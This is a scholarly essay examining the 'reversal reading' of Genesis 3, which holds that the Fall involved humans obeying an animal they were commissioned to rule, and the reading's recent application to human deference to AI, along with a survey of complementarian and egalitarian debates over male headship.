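# The Fall as Obedience to a Creature: A Reading of Genesis 3 and Its Application to AI

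## The story, the commission to rule and the claim

The Fall is the Christian name for the event in Genesis 3 in which the first man and woman, Adam and Eve, disobey God and lose their home in the Garden of Eden. Most accounts of their sin focus on the command they broke when they ate the fruit of a tree God had forbidden. Some interpreters add that the advice to eat it came from an animal, whereas God had told human beings in Genesis 1 to rule the animals. The reversal reading is the view that Adam and Eve's sin included obeying a creature placed under their rule. Some theologians and pastors now apply this reading to artificial intelligence, arguing that a machine, too, should rank below the people who consult it.

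The scholarship on Genesis is very old and very large, but the work applying it to AI is recent, sparse and mostly essays and blog posts. An argument that applies Genesis 3 to AI is therefore much better supported in its reading of the text than in its application.

### Genesis 1–3 in brief

Genesis opens with God making the world in six days. On the sixth, after making the land animals, God says "Let us make humanity in our image", and that they are to rule the fish, the birds, the livestock and everything that moves on the earth. God makes them male and female, blesses them, and tells them to multiply, fill the earth, subdue it and rule its animals (1:26-28). God immediately limits this commission to rule by assigning humans a diet of plants and fruit. As the biblical scholar Arthur Walker-Jones (2017) points out in *Naming the Human Animal*, God permits people to eat animals only after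 the flood.

The second chapter tells the creation story again, in a different order and, on the usual scholarly view, from a different source. God forms a man from the ground and puts him in a garden to work it and look after it. God allows him to eat from every tree except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and warns him that he will die on the day he eats from that one. God then says it is not good for the man to be alone, forms the animals and birds, and brings them to him to name. The man names them all but finds no fitting partner among them (2:15-20). God then makes the woman from the man's side.

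The serpent in chapter 3 is the shrewdest of the wild animals God has made. It asks the woman whether God really forbade every tree in the garden. She answers that God forbade only the tree in the middle, on pain of death. The serpent replies that they will not die, and that God knows the fruit will open their eyes and make them like God, knowing good and evil. The woman sees that the fruit looks good to eat and desirable for wisdom. She eats some and gives some to her husband, who also eats. They notice that they are naked, sew fig leaves together and hide.

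God questions the man, who blames the woman, and then the woman, who blames the serpent. God sentences the serpent without questioning it. It will crawl on its belly, and its offspring and the woman's will be enemies. The woman will bear children in pain, and her husband will rule over her. God tells the man that because he listened to his wife and ate, the ground will yield him food only through toil until he returns to it as dust (3:1-19). Nobody in the chapter mentions the commission to rule, so a reader who thinks it bears on the crime has to bring it in from chapter 1.

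### The image of God as a royal office

The commission accompanies the statement that human beings bear God's image, but Genesis contains no definition of that phrase. The phrase occurs in only three places in the Old Testament, all in the first nine chapters of Genesis. For most of Christian history, theologians took the image to be the rational mind, which people have and animals lack. In the twentieth century, the Swiss theologian Karl Barth located it in people's relationship with God and in the relationship between man and woman.

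The royal interpretation ties the image of God to the commission to rule. It holds that bearing the image means, mainly or partly, ruling creation as God's representative. In *The Liberating Image?* (1994), the Old Testament scholar J. Richard Middleton reported a "virtual consensus" for this view among specialists. He had guessed that about 85 per cent of them held it, but then read a survey of a century of research that put the agreement considerably higher. Walker-Jones (2017) describes the same consensus, but by quoting Middleton. The dissenters include serious scholars such as Claus Westermann, who wrote a three-part commentary on Genesis and held a modified form of Barth's view, and James Barr, who thought the biblical writer had left the meaning open on purpose.

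Part of the case comes from the chapter itself, where God proposes to make humanity in his image and, in the same verse, says "let them rule". God also acts like a king throughout, creating by decree and speaking to what sounds like a royal court ("Let us make"). Psalm 8 has the same pairing, placing human beings a little lower than God (or the angels, in some translations) and all other creatures under their feet.

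The rest comes from Israel's neighbours. Gerhard von Rad, whom the theologian Noreen Herzfeld quotes in *Theology and Technology*, compared humanity to the statues that kings put up in provinces where they did not appear in person. Middleton (2015), in the encyclopedia article *Image of God*, finds a closer parallel in the kings themselves. Egyptian and Mesopotamian texts call certain kings the image of a particular god, meaning that the god ruled the nation through them, much as a statue made the god present in a temple. In Genesis the title applies to everyone, male and female.

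In his 1994 essay, Middleton goes further. He dates the final form of Genesis to the sixth century BC, when many Judeans lived as exiles in Babylon, and contrasts it with the *Enuma Elish*, the Babylonian creation poem. In that poem the gods execute a defeated rebel, and one of them makes human beings from his blood to do the lower gods' drudgery. Compared with that story, a chapter that gives every human being a king's title would have been good news to the exiles. This argument is attractive but less secure than the royal interpretation itself. Middleton counts only about half a dozen Mesopotamian texts that call a king a god's image, and he acknowledges that most scholars trace the idea to Egypt. His dating rests partly on an argument from silence, since the image does not appear in the rest of the Old Testament.

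The reversal reading doesn't depend on the royal interpretation, since Genesis 1:28 explicitly gives humans the commission to rule, whatever the image means. But the royal interpretation makes the couple's failure more serious, because if humans exist to rule the animals, then by taking direction from one they fail at their basic role. If the image is reason, their failure looks more like bad judgment, and it matters less that the adviser is an animal.

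### What "rule" permits

Many people have distrusted the idea of human rule over nature for half a century, and much of that distrust goes back to a lecture by the historian Lynn White. White (1967), in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis*, argued that how people treat their surroundings depends on what they believe about their own place in them. In his account, Western Christianity taught that God planned the whole creation for human benefit and that Adam established dominance over the animals by naming them. It also drove out the old belief in spirits of springs and trees, which had obliged people to placate the spirits of a grove before felling it. When science and technology combined in the nineteenth century, they gave enormous power to a culture with few inhibitions about using it. White concluded that Christianity "bears a huge burden of guilt".

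This goes too far as an account of Genesis. God calls the light, the seas and the animals good before any humans exist to use them, and blesses the fish and birds in their own right. White was mostly writing about effects, though, and he noted himself that the Greek-speaking East was just as Christian but showed little technological drive after the late seventh century. He attributed this to a difference in piety, but it also means that the same verses did not lead to the same conduct everywhere. White's remedy was Francis of Assisi, who he said tried to replace man's monarchy over creation with a democracy of all creatures.

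Most Christian replies to White have tried to show that "rule" means care. Norman Habel, a biblical scholar who led the Earth Bible project in Adelaide, argues in *The Birth, the Curse and the Greening of Earth* (2011) that this cannot work. As he describes the usual defence, "rule" is royal language, so the first humans are model kings, and because the model king in Psalm 72 looks after the poor, ruling the earth means looking after it. Habel objects that the Hebrew verb for "rule" appears in Psalm 72 only where the king's dominion stretches from sea to sea and his enemies lick the dust. The verb for "subdue" is harsher still. Other biblical writers use it for forcing freed slaves back into slavery and for the conquest of Canaan. In the earlier scenes of Genesis 1, the earth is God's partner in bringing forth plants and animals. Habel thinks the commission breaks with those scenes by making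 the earth a victim.

Critics have objected to Habel's method. CASE's *To 'rule over' and 'subdue' the creation*, an essay from an Australian Christian study centre, explains that his kind of reading begins by discounting a passage's human-centred bias and siding with its non-human characters. Rocha's *OT approaches Creation Covenant the Prophetic Imagination* (2026), from a Christian conservation charity, objects that Genesis centres on God, so reading it from Earth's perspective distorts it as badly as reading it from humanity's. Neither point affects Habel's argument about the verbs, which anyone can check with a concordance. However, he reads Psalm 72 too narrowly. A few lines after the king's enemies lick the dust, the psalmist says that other kings should serve this king because he rescues the needy.

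Middleton argues from context instead. If human beings rule as God's image, he argues in the 2015 article, they should learn how to rule from the way God rules in the same chapter. There God makes the world without a fight, unlike the gods of the *Enuma Elish*, and gives fertility and power to the creatures. Genesis 2 then puts the man to work tending a garden. In the 1994 essay Middleton turns to the New Testament, where Jesus tells his disciples to use power by serving. He grants that people have used the language of dominion to justify oppression, and names a movement on the American Christian right whose use of it alarms him. I don't think his argument from context should be dismissed on vocabulary alone, but his claim about the vocabulary is weaker. He holds that "rule" and "subdue" once meant no more than strenuous farming, herding and craft, which is hard to reconcile with the use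 of these words for slaves and conquest.

Readers are similarly divided over the naming of the animals. White saw it as dominance. Walker-Jones counted 73 naming formulas in Genesis and found that in 34 of them parents name their children. Hagar, an enslaved woman, even names God, over whom she has no power. Walker-Jones concludes that the man in Eden names the animals as a parent might, with authority but also with kinship.

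White, Habel and Middleton agree that Genesis 1 puts human beings over the animals, which is the point the reversal reading most needs. They differ on what this position allows humans to do and on whether it is desirable. White's democracy of creatures would leave no rank to reverse. In Middleton's version, humans rule by serving, and a ruler of that kind may listen to his subjects and probably should. Listening to the serpent would then not be wrong in itself, and the fault would have to lie in letting it decide.

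### The claim in seven premises

A blog post on AI from Young Life, a Christian youth ministry, summarizes the reversal reading: in the garden "we see humans abdicating responsibility to an animal". The reading assumes a created order in which God ranks above human beings and human beings rank above animals. Some versions also rank man above woman. The reading has four premises.

1. God gave human beings rule over the animals.
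2. The serpent was one of those animals.
3. The man and woman took its word over God's.
4. This reversal of rank was part of the wrong, and not only its occasion.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth point. Someone can accept the other three and still hold that the sin was eating forbidden fruit, and that the serpent is there because a temptation story needs a tempter. If the couple would have been just as guilty had an angel given them the same advice, then the adviser's rank was incidental to the sin.

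The extension to AI adds three more.

5. AI is a made thing under human rule.
6. People defer to it where they ought to judge for themselves or obey God.
7. This repeats the fault in Eden.

The fifth is less obvious than it sounds, because the commission mentions animals and the earth but not artefacts. Christian writers tend to treat technology as a tool people use to rule, which makes AI unlike the serpent, one of the creatures people were told to rule. The theologian Michael Bird, in *AI and the Creation Mandate*, asks whether AI can help people carry out the commission, and Herzfeld, following von Rad, treats making technology as one way of joining in God's ordering of the world.

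The sixth depends on what "defer" means. Deference is adopting another's judgment in place of one's own because it is theirs. Reliance is using a source or tool as an input while still making the judgment oneself and answering for it. The writers who worry about AI mostly have deference in mind. pastormiles, in *Tools, Not Taskmasters*, asks whether the technology extends a person's capacity or turns that person into a managed unit in someone else's system. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* treats domineering over AI and submitting to it in worship as opposite vices. Genesis cannot settle how often people actually defer, which is a question for experiments and surveys.

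The seventh premise depends on the fourth. If rank played no part in what went wrong in Eden, handing one's judgment to a machine may still be foolish or even sinful, but it does not repeat the Fall in the sense the reversal reading requires. The next sections test the seven premises in order, starting with the Hebrew text.

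## Evidence from the wording and sequence of Genesis 2–3

### The serpent as a beast of the field

The second premise, that the serpent was one of the animals, has the strongest support in the Hebrew of the premises about Eden. The narrator introduces the serpent (*nahash*, the ordinary word for a snake) as "the craftiest of all the beasts of the field" that God had made (3:1, translated by Chapman in *The Breath of Life*, 2019). The narrator has already used "beast of the field" for the animals that God formed from the ground and brought to the man (2:19). God uses the phrase again when cursing the serpent more than all the livestock and all the beasts of the field (3:14).

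Genesis states the second premise about as plainly as a narrative can, though a few interpreters argue that the Hebrew of 3:1 only compares the serpent with the beasts and need not count it as one of them. They take it for a heavenly being. The grammar allows this reading but hardly favours it. Genesis 37:3 uses the same construction for Jacob loving Joseph more than all his sons, and Joseph is one of the sons. Fretheim (1994), in *Is Genesis 3 a Fall Story?*, adds that the woman shows no fear or surprise when the serpent speaks, as if it were a natural part of her world. Readers began to identify the serpent with Satan only later.

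Placing the serpent under the commission to rule requires one more step, because the term "beast of the field" does not occur in Genesis 1. That chapter sorts land animals into livestock, creeping things and "beasts of the earth". The commentators Victor Hamilton and Gordon Wenham, both quoted in the blog post *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* (2026), count reptiles among the creeping things, which God lists in 1:26 among the animals that humans will rule. The serpent therefore falls under the commission, though the narrator of chapter 3 doesn't use the commission's terms for it.

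### Naming the animals and guarding the garden

Chapter 2 has no verb for ruling. Readers who see human authority over animals there usually find it in the naming scene (2:19-20). Hamilton calls the naming the first fulfilment of God's directive in Genesis 1. H. L. Ellison, another commentator in the same blog post, explains that giving a person a name was a sign of authority in the ancient world, and cites two passages in 2 Kings. In both, a foreign conqueror renames a grown man he has just put on Judah's throne. These political renamings are a poor match for a first naming. Walker-Jones's comparison with parents naming their children fits the scene better.

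God's stated purpose, to find the man a helper, has nothing to do with government either. In *The Great Reversal*, Stefanovic (1994) says that the naming of the animals emphasises the man's loneliness, but then describes the scene as one of human lordship over them.

Chapman makes a more original argument by comparing how God makes the man and the animals. God forms the man from the ground and breathes into his nostrils, and the man becomes a "living being" (2:7). God also forms the animals from the ground, but he brings them to the man, and the words "living being" appear when the man names them. She infers that the man's naming did for the animals what God's breath had done for him, which would place him above them as a junior partner in their creation. But the phrase is awkward in the Hebrew sentence, and many translators simply have the man naming "each living creature". The comparison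 also shows how much the man and the animals share, since both come from the ground and both are living beings.

The charge in 2:15, where God puts the man in the garden to work it and guard it, is more promising. The verb for "guard", *shamar*, can simply mean looking after something, as when Jacob offers to keep his uncle's flock (30:31). It can also mean armed defence, as when the cherubim guard the way to the tree of life at the end of the story (3:24). Chapman, drawing on a study of Eden by Catherine McDowell, points out that elsewhere "work" and "guard" occur together only in descriptions of the duties of the Levites, who served at Israel's tent shrine and kept unauthorised people away from it.

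Chapman thinks the man failed in this duty by keeping quiet. He alone had heard God give the command, so only he could have recognised that the serpent was misquoting God. The narrator says in 3:6 that he was "with her", yet he let the conversation continue. The Hebrew doesn't specify how long he had been there, and in some early retellings he arrives only after the serpent has finished speaking. Chapman's reading is close to the reversal reading but distinct from it, because failing to stop the serpent is different from obeying the serpent. God had also made the serpent, so it was not an intruder.

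McDowell's study is useful to the reversal reading in another way. She reads the verb for God placing the man in the garden as something like "install", as Mesopotamian priests installed a god's statue. Their ritual took two days and ended in an orchard by a river, where the priests washed and opened the statue's mouth to bring it to life. Other scholars Chapman cites compare Eden to the gardens of Near Eastern kings. If they are right, chapter 2 has its own royal figure, and the reversal reading doesn't depend on chapter 1 for one.

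### "Listened to the voice of"

In Hebrew, to listen to someone's voice often means to do what they want. God tells the man that he is being sentenced because "you have listened to the voice of your woman" and eaten from the tree (3:17). The idiom covers advice as well as orders. When the childless Sarai suggests that Abram have a child with her slave Hagar, Abram listens to her voice (16:2). The Theopolis Institute's *Jesus in the Garden* treats this scene as patterned on Eden.

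In Genesis 16, Sarai only makes a suggestion, yet the narrator describes Abram's response with the same idiom that God uses in Eden. This removes one objection to the reversal reading, which is that "obedience" is too strong a word because the serpent never gives an order. The serpent asks a question, contradicts God's warning and predicts what will happen if the couple eat. First Things' *The Serpent's Lie* notes that many modern scholars read its opening words as a half-finished remark that the woman interrupts, rather than as a question. Fretheim finds no coercion in the scene and points out that the serpent doesn't even hold out the fruit.

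A harder difficulty is that God faults the man for listening to his wife's voice (3:17). Nobody in the chapter accuses anyone of listening to the serpent's voice, and the woman says that the serpent tricked her (3:13). The idiom also doesn't imply that the speaker ranks below the listener. God later tells Abraham to listen to Sarah's voice (21:12), and then blesses him for listening to God's own (22:18). The man's listening was wrong because it led him to eat from the tree that God had forbidden.

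The woman says nothing to the man in the scene, so it is unclear what he listened to. In Chapman's view, either the narrator left out a conversation or the man's "listening" was his silence while his wife talked with the serpent. The second option would slightly support the reversal reading, because the man would then have heard the serpent's argument himself and gone along with it.

Whether the woman took the serpent's word depends on a single verse, Genesis 3:6. She starts by correcting the serpent, but Chapman notes that both of them call God simply Elohim, the general Hebrew word for God, whereas everywhere else in the story the narrator adds the personal name YHWH. The serpent leaves out the name first. When the woman makes her decision in 3:6, she sees that the tree is good for food, pleasing to look at and desirable for wisdom. Chapman observes that she does not think about God, the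 serpent or the man at any point in that decision.

The woman's choice sounds more like reliance than deference, because she listens to the serpent and then looks at the tree and judges for herself. However, only two of her reasons come from what she sees. The third, that the fruit confers wisdom, can't be seen and sounds like the serpent's promise. She also acts as though the serpent were right that they would not die. For the woman, then, Genesis implies the third premise, that the couple took the serpent's word over God's. The evidence is weaker for the man, because the only voice God blames him for heeding is his wife's.

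### Enmity, dust and Cain

God sentences the serpent to crawl and eat dust (3:14), and its enmity with the woman's offspring will bring blows to the head and the heel (3:15). Chapman reads this punishment as restoring the hierarchy. In her view, it implies that the serpent's crime was arrogance. The serpent rose high enough above the other animals to start a conversation with the woman, so it has to live lower than most of them.

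David Clines, whom Stefanovic quotes, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks man was "the acknowledged master" of the animals in chapter 2, and 3:15 turns this mastery into a perpetual struggle. On his reading, the verse breaks up the ranking that the other scholar thinks it restores. Both assume that humans had ranked above the animals beforehand, which 3:15 cannot prove. Many English Bibles favour the human side by having the woman's offspring "crush" the serpent's head while the serpent only "strikes" a heel, but the Hebrew has the same verb for both blows. Moberly's (2015) essay on the verse, *What Will Happen to the Serpent?*, has "unending struggle" in its subtitle.

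The only ranking God states is among animals. The serpent was the shrewdest (*arum*) of the beasts and becomes the most cursed (*arur*), a wordplay that marks its fall among the animals. Fretheim takes the curse to mean isolation from the animal community, and Hamilton would translate "banned" rather than "cursed" for much the same reason.

The serpent's sentence to eat dust offers some indirect support. Eating or licking dust is a biblical image of a beaten enemy, and Stefanovic compares Psalm 72:9, where the king's enemies lick the dust. Habel noted that the verb for "rule" from Genesis 1 appears just before that line in the psalm, so the serpent is in the posture of someone a king has subdued. But Isaiah and Micah also use the image for the humiliation of nations, and it doesn't require a royal victor.

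A more direct statement about ruling comes one chapter later. Cain is angry with his brother Abel, and God warns him that sin is crouching at the door, that it desires him and that he must rule over it (4:7). The crouching suggests an animal, and Jacob later uses the same verb for a lion (49:9). Someone who already accepts the reversal reading will take this as God giving Cain a second chance at the task his parents failed. The verse belongs to the same strand of Genesis as the Eden story, so proponents of the reading can cite it without relying on chapter 1.

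However, Genesis 4:7 uses the verb *mashal* for ruling, while Genesis 1:26-28 uses *radah*. *Sin and the New Adam*, a chapter from a Warhorn Media book on men and women in the church, reads *mashal* as suggesting force and *radah* as gentler. Habel's evidence on *radah* makes this doubtful, and Psalm 8 uses *mashal* for human rule over the animals, so the two verbs can overlap. The main problem with linking 4:7 to the commission is that it has a much closer parallel in 3:16. It repeats, almost word for word, God's statement to the woman that her desire will be for her husband and that he will rule over her. Also, Cain has to master sin, which the verse only pictures as an animal.

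### The order of the characters

Some scholars find the reversal more in the story's design than in any single word. Walsh (1977), in *Genesis 2:4b-3:24*, took what he called a synchronic approach, studying the text as it stands rather than its history. Stefanovic quotes his conclusion that the story is "a highly structured unit". Walsh also found a ranking in the story. The Biblical Archaeology Society quotes him as calling the man "the highest of creatures", with the woman closely associated but subordinate, and criticises him for ignoring feminist scholarship on the chapters. Whatever one thinks about the woman's place, his ranking puts the serpent below the man.

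Wenham's 1987 commentary divides the story into seven scenes that mirror one another around the fourth, in which the man and the woman eat the fruit. God acts alone in the first scene while the man is passive, and God drives the man out in the last. God makes the animals and the woman in the second scene and passes sentence on the serpent, the woman and the man in the sixth. The serpent and the woman talk in the third, and God questions the couple in the fifth. Bible Portal reproduces this scheme in its study notes.

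The second and sixth scenes have matching casts only if the serpent stands for all the animals. In *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?*, Wenham says that "the serpent represents the animals". This helps the reversal reading because it treats the serpent as one of the animals rather than a special case. The central scene helps less, because only the man and the woman act in it and the serpent has already left the narrative.

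Stefanovic also arranges chapters 2 and 3 as a mirror, with 19 pairs of matching details, two of which concern animals. One pairs the animals' harmony with the man in chapter 2 with an animal's deception of him in chapter 3. The other pairs the man's lordship over the animals with his fear and nakedness as he hides from God. Some of the other pairs are forced. For example, one matches the four branches of a river in Eden with four objects of God's curses, though Stefanovic admits that God never curses two of them. The "great reversal" of the title is the general change from order to disorder, and human rank is a small part of it.

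The order in which the characters appear is easier to check:

| Scene | Order of the characters | How it compares with the ranking man, woman, animal |
|---|---|---|
| Creation (2:7-22) | man, animals, woman | Differs: God makes the animals before the woman |
| Temptation (3:1-6) | serpent, woman, man | Exact reverse |
| Questioning (3:9-13) | man, woman | Same, but God never questions the serpent |
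| Sentencing (3:14-19) | serpent, woman, man | Exact reverse, with God speaking |

The temptation passes from the animal to the woman to the man, and God's questions go in the opposite direction, from the man to the woman, but stop before the serpent. The order of the temptation reverses a ranking that scholars have inferred, not the order of creation, which in reverse would be woman, animals, man. Claus Westermann thought God's failure to question the serpent was a deliberate omission, according to a blog post on his work, *Claus Westermann “Creation”* (2026). He thought the narrator left evil a mystery by not explaining the serpent's motive.

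The order of sentencing is harder to reconcile with Chapman's reading. If the order of the characters shows their rank, God adopts the serpent's reversed order just when, in Chapman's view, he is putting things right. A simpler explanation covers both scenes. God questions the man first, follows the blame back to the serpent, and then passes sentence in the order in which they offended. A writer with no interest in rank could have told the story this way.

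The order of creation in Genesis is a poor guide to rank. In chapter 1, God makes human beings last and gives them charge of what came before. Patheos' *Rethinking Order in Genesis* argues from this that whatever comes later in the creation story is an advance on what came earlier. That rule would place the woman above the man.

### Two writers and one book

Source criticism, the study of the separate written sources thought to lie behind a biblical book, raises a more basic objection. According to Milne (1988) in *Eve and Adam*, scholars usually attribute Genesis 1:1–2:4a to a Priestly source, P, and 2:4b–3:24 to the Yahwist source, J, named after its name for God. P is repetitive and formulaic, while J reads like a good story. Oxford University Press' *Creations Genesis 1–3*, a textbook chapter, adds that the two accounts portray God differently.

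Source critics assign the commission to rule to the Priestly source (P) and the story of the serpent to the Yahwist (J). Neither of the commission's two verbs, *radah* ("rule") and *kabash* ("subdue"), occurs in chapters 2 and 3, and nobody there says that humans rule animals. In the classic form of the documentary hypothesis, J is also older than P, so its author could not have meant the serpent's success as a breach of a commission that no one had yet written down.

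One answer is that J contains its own ideas about human authority, in the naming of the animals, the guarding of the garden and the garden's possible royal setting. This answer has some merit, but those passages imply at most that human beings rank above the animals. The first premise, that God gave human beings rule over the animals, is explicit in Genesis 1 but only a plausible inference from Genesis 2.

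The other answer is canonical reading, which interprets the Bible in its final form and uses one passage to explain another even if they have separate origins. Whoever joined the two accounts seems to have wanted people to read them together. The phrase "the heavens and the earth" opens chapter 1 and recurs in 2:4, which then reverses it to "the earth and the heavens". First Things' *Literary Patterns in Genesis*, an essay on Wenham's work, treats the verse as both the start of a new section and a link to the previous one. Emmrich (2001), in *The Temptation Narrative of Genesis 3:1-6*, reads the temptation as a prelude to the first five books of the Bible and to Israel's history. Fretheim complains that some scholars refuse to use even chapter 1 to understand God in chapter 3.

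The canonical reply is right that anyone who reads Genesis from the beginning reaches the serpent with the commission fresh in mind and can reasonably connect the two. But this shows only that a reader may notice the reversal, not that a writer or editor put it there. The editor who linked the accounts at 2:4 could have added a similar link at 3:1 or 3:17 but did not.

Canonical readers also have to account for the rest of Genesis. The Old Testament scholar Richard Hess holds that the sins of the following chapters do not alter human dominion, and cites 5:1-3 and 9:1-6. In 9:1-6, God makes every animal fear human beings after the flood. So even if the couple inverted the created order in Eden, they did not lose their place in it.

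### Whether the story tells of a Fall, and whether the serpent lied

The reversal reading assumes that something went badly wrong in Eden. Barr (1992), in *The Garden of Eden and the Hope of Immortality*, argues that the story is about a chance of immortality that human beings briefly had and quickly lost, not about the origin of sin and death. He compares the couple to people who have a big red switch on the wall and a notice forbidding anyone to touch it. An imposing official in uniform tells them that it is perfectly safe, so they throw it and the house blows up. The story works just as well when a man whose uniform suggests authority replaces the animal.

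Fretheim reports Barr's arguments and answers them. Barr points out that the rest of the Hebrew Bible never refers to the story, and Fretheim replies that it seldom refers to any story in Genesis, including Abraham's near-sacrifice of Isaac. Barr notes that words such as "sin" and "rebellion" do not appear in the story, but Fretheim thinks a concrete narrative can describe sin without naming it. Barr also argues that God called the first humans good, not perfect, so they had no perfection to fall from. Fretheim agrees that they were not perfect but denies that this made sin natural or inevitable.

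Fretheim himself gives up much of the traditional doctrine. In his account, Adam and Eve don't become totally depraved, and God assumes that Cain can still master sin. Sin becomes pervasive only over chapters 3 to 6, starting with the couple's act. That is enough for the reversal reading, which needs a real wrong in Eden but no particular theory of how sin spread.

Scholars also disagree about whether the serpent lied. God warns that the man will die on the day he eats (2:17), but the couple survive that day, and Adam lives to 930. God later confirms (3:22) that the man has come to know good and evil, as the serpent promised. Fretheim calls the serpent a truth-teller, though perhaps not one who tells the whole truth. *The Serpent's Lie* argues that the serpent mixes truth with falsehood, as any clever liar does.

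Fretheim cites R. W. L. Moberly's article *Did the serpent get it right?* (1988) for the idea that God's warning came true in another sense, because the couple began to experience death within life. Barr later wrote about whether God had lied. Moberly replied in *Did the Interpreters Get it Right?* (2008), accepting that "lie" was the wrong word for God's warning but arguing that the issue needed to be reframed.

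The debate over whether the serpent lied matters to the reversal reading, which fits a truthful serpent better than a lying one. If the serpent simply lied, the woman's mistake was to believe something false, and the serpent's rank isn't needed to explain it. If it told the truth, or most of it, the fault must lie somewhere else, perhaps in whose word she acted on.

It fits Fretheim's own explanation equally well. He thinks the basic sin was mistrust, and that disobedience and pride were symptoms of it. In his account, the couple learned that God had not told them everything, and they turned only to created things instead of raising this with God. This is close to the reversal reading, but Fretheim's distinction is between God and everything God created, including the serpent, the tree and other people. Whether the couple's adviser ranked above or below them makes no difference to his account.

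### Whether rank was part of the wrong

God has four chances to mention the serpent's rank, but he never says that an animal should not have advised a human being, or that a human being should not have listened to one. He asks the man whether he has eaten from the forbidden tree, and he asks the woman what she has done. Right after the woman complains that the serpent tricked her, he tells it that he is cursing it "because you have done this". Then he charges the man with heeding his wife and breaking the command.

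Several commentators have concluded that the serpent's nature hardly matters. The Asbury Bible Commentary's *The fall of man* treats the interpretation of the serpent as immaterial to the plot. Von Rad called the mention of the snake almost incidental and thought the narrator was anxious to leave the blame with the human beings. This may go too far, since the narrator classed the serpent with the beasts when the word "serpent" alone would have been enough. But the same clause also explains the serpent's skill as a tempter and sets up the play on "shrewd", "naked" and "cursed", so establishing rank is not its only purpose.

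A story in 1 Kings 13 is close to a test case. God forbids a prophet from Judah to eat or drink in Bethel. An older prophet claims that an angel told him to bring the visitor home for a meal, and the narrator says he is lying. The visitor goes back with him and eats. God condemns him for disobeying the command, and a lion kills him on the road. The story closely parallels Eden, with its forbidden food and plausible adviser, but this adviser is a senior colleague who claims an angel's authority, so the visitor's guilt doesn't depend on his having listened to someone beneath him.

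This shows that a biblical writer could tell such a story without any reversal of rank. It doesn't show that rank was irrelevant in Eden, where the offence might have been worse because the adviser was an animal. Genesis doesn't settle the fourth premise. The best evidence for it is that the temptation passes from serpent to woman to man, an order that someone who has just read the commission to rule can fairly take as a reversal. God's own account of the offence is the strongest evidence against the premise.

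## The dispute over whether man's authority over woman was part of the order

The temptation in Eden passes from the serpent to the woman and from her to the man. Readers who see this as a reversal of the created order disagree over whether the reversal happens once or twice. Some rank the order as God, man, woman, animal, so the woman reverses it by heeding the serpent and the man reverses it again by heeding her. Others rank it as God, human beings, animals, so only heeding the serpent counts as a reversal.

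The longer chain, which places man above woman, is defended by complementarians, Christians who hold that men and women have equal worth but that God gave husbands the job of leading. Egalitarians deny that God gave husbands any such authority. The Gospel Coalition's *5 Evidences of Complementarian Gender Roles in Genesis 1-2*, which Denny Burk adapted from his own book, uses arrows to show the chain running from God to man to woman in creation, and from serpent to woman to man in the temptation. Reformed Classicalist's sermon *Dissecting Deception* puts it more bluntly: "When man stands behind woman, mankind bows to the beasts." It calls this a reversal of the hierarchy of the sixth day. But on the sixth day God gives male and female rule over the animals together and gives neither rule over the other, so the case for placing man above woman has to come from chapters 2 and 3.

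Linsley (2019), on a personal blog about Genesis, describes the reversal without referring to man's authority over woman. She writes that Eve, in a sense the crown of creation, obeyed the serpent and "became subjected to a creature of low estate".

### The case for male headship before the sin

The Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood, the main complementarian organisation, claims in its Danvers Statement that God established Adam's headship in marriage before the Fall. The pastor John Piper, who drafted the statement, reads out this claim in Desiring God's *Sexual Complementarity*. Ortlund makes the fullest argument for it from Genesis in *Male-Female Equality and Male Headship*, a chapter in a 1991 collection that Piper edited with Wayne Grudem.

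Ortlund defines headship as the man's "primary responsibility to lead the partnership", and distinguishes it from domination, in which a man asserts his will with no regard for the woman's worth. He grants that Genesis 1 gives both the man and the woman rule over the animals. In his paraphrase of the temptation, the serpent addresses the woman as "Queen Eve", but Ortlund still makes her Adam's "second-in-command in world rulership". He admits that Genesis never states male headship and offers only "more or less obvious hints".

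Complementarians find most of their hints of the man's authority in chapter 2. God makes the man first, then makes the woman from him and for him, as his helper. The man names her, as he had named the animals, and Ortlund calls this naming a royal prerogative. Burk adds that God gave the command about the tree to the man before the woman existed, and called him to account first. Chapman offers another argument that complementarians could use. God breathes directly into the man alone, and the Psalms and Job connect God's breath with speech and the power to create, so she infers that the man received an authoritative voice to guard the garden with.

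Ortlund thinks the serpent approached the woman because she was the helper, and spoke to her to attack Adam's headship, but Genesis gives no reason for the serpent's choice. Ortlund's argument has more support in 3:17, where God sentences the man because he listened to his wife and ate. Ortlund thinks Adam sinned in two ways, by breaking the command and by abandoning his headship. Peter Gentry, writing for the Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood (CBMW), also thinks God faults Adam for following his wife's lead.

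This verse is the best evidence for the longer chain, because it is the only place in the chapter where God blames someone for whom they listened to. But it has a simpler explanation. According to Hess, in *The roles of the woman and the man in Genesis 3*, the man should have known better because God had given him the command directly. That would be just as true if his wife were his equal. Even on Ortlund's account, the man leads "with the counsel and help of the woman", so listening to her cannot be wrong in itself. That leaves the fault of letting her advice outweigh God's command, which he could have committed with an adviser of any rank.

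Complementarians also rely on the New Testament. The first letter to Timothy forbids a woman to teach or have authority over a man, "for Adam was formed first, then Eve" (2:12-13). Duncan, in *Equality with and without Innocence*, treats Paul's use of Genesis as definitive. Hess (2005), in *Genesis 1-3*, replies that the writer cannot have meant to base male authority on the order of creation, because that would misread Genesis. This reply is weak because it assumes Hess is right about Genesis in order to rule out the obvious sense of the letter. The letter is serious support for the longer chain if one accepts Paul's interpretation as binding, as some Christians do, and otherwise shows how one early Christian read the story.

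### Joint rule, the firstborn and the helper

Egalitarians start from Genesis 1:28, where God speaks to the man and the woman together. CBE International's *The Genesis of Equality* calls rule over creation their "joint function". Complementarians agree, but the man could still have had authority over the woman, just as two people can share command of a ship's crew while one outranks the other. Ortlund argues that God's choice of "man" as the name for the whole race "whispers male headship". Hess answers that Hebrew had no other common word for humanity. Hebrew also has no neuter gender, and nobody takes its many feminine nouns as evidence of female headship.

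The argument from the order of creation depends on the privileges of a firstborn son. Hess objects that no biblical law gives the firstborn authority over his siblings, and that in Genesis the younger Isaac, Jacob and Joseph all surpass older brothers. Gentry takes such exceptions as proof that the firstborn normally had priority. Hess also cites *Atrahasis*, a Babylonian poem known from a copy of about 1630 BC, which mentions the woman before the man in describing human creation and marriage. The society that produced the poem gave husbands even more power than Israel did, so at least this writer did not use the order of the sexes to show rank.

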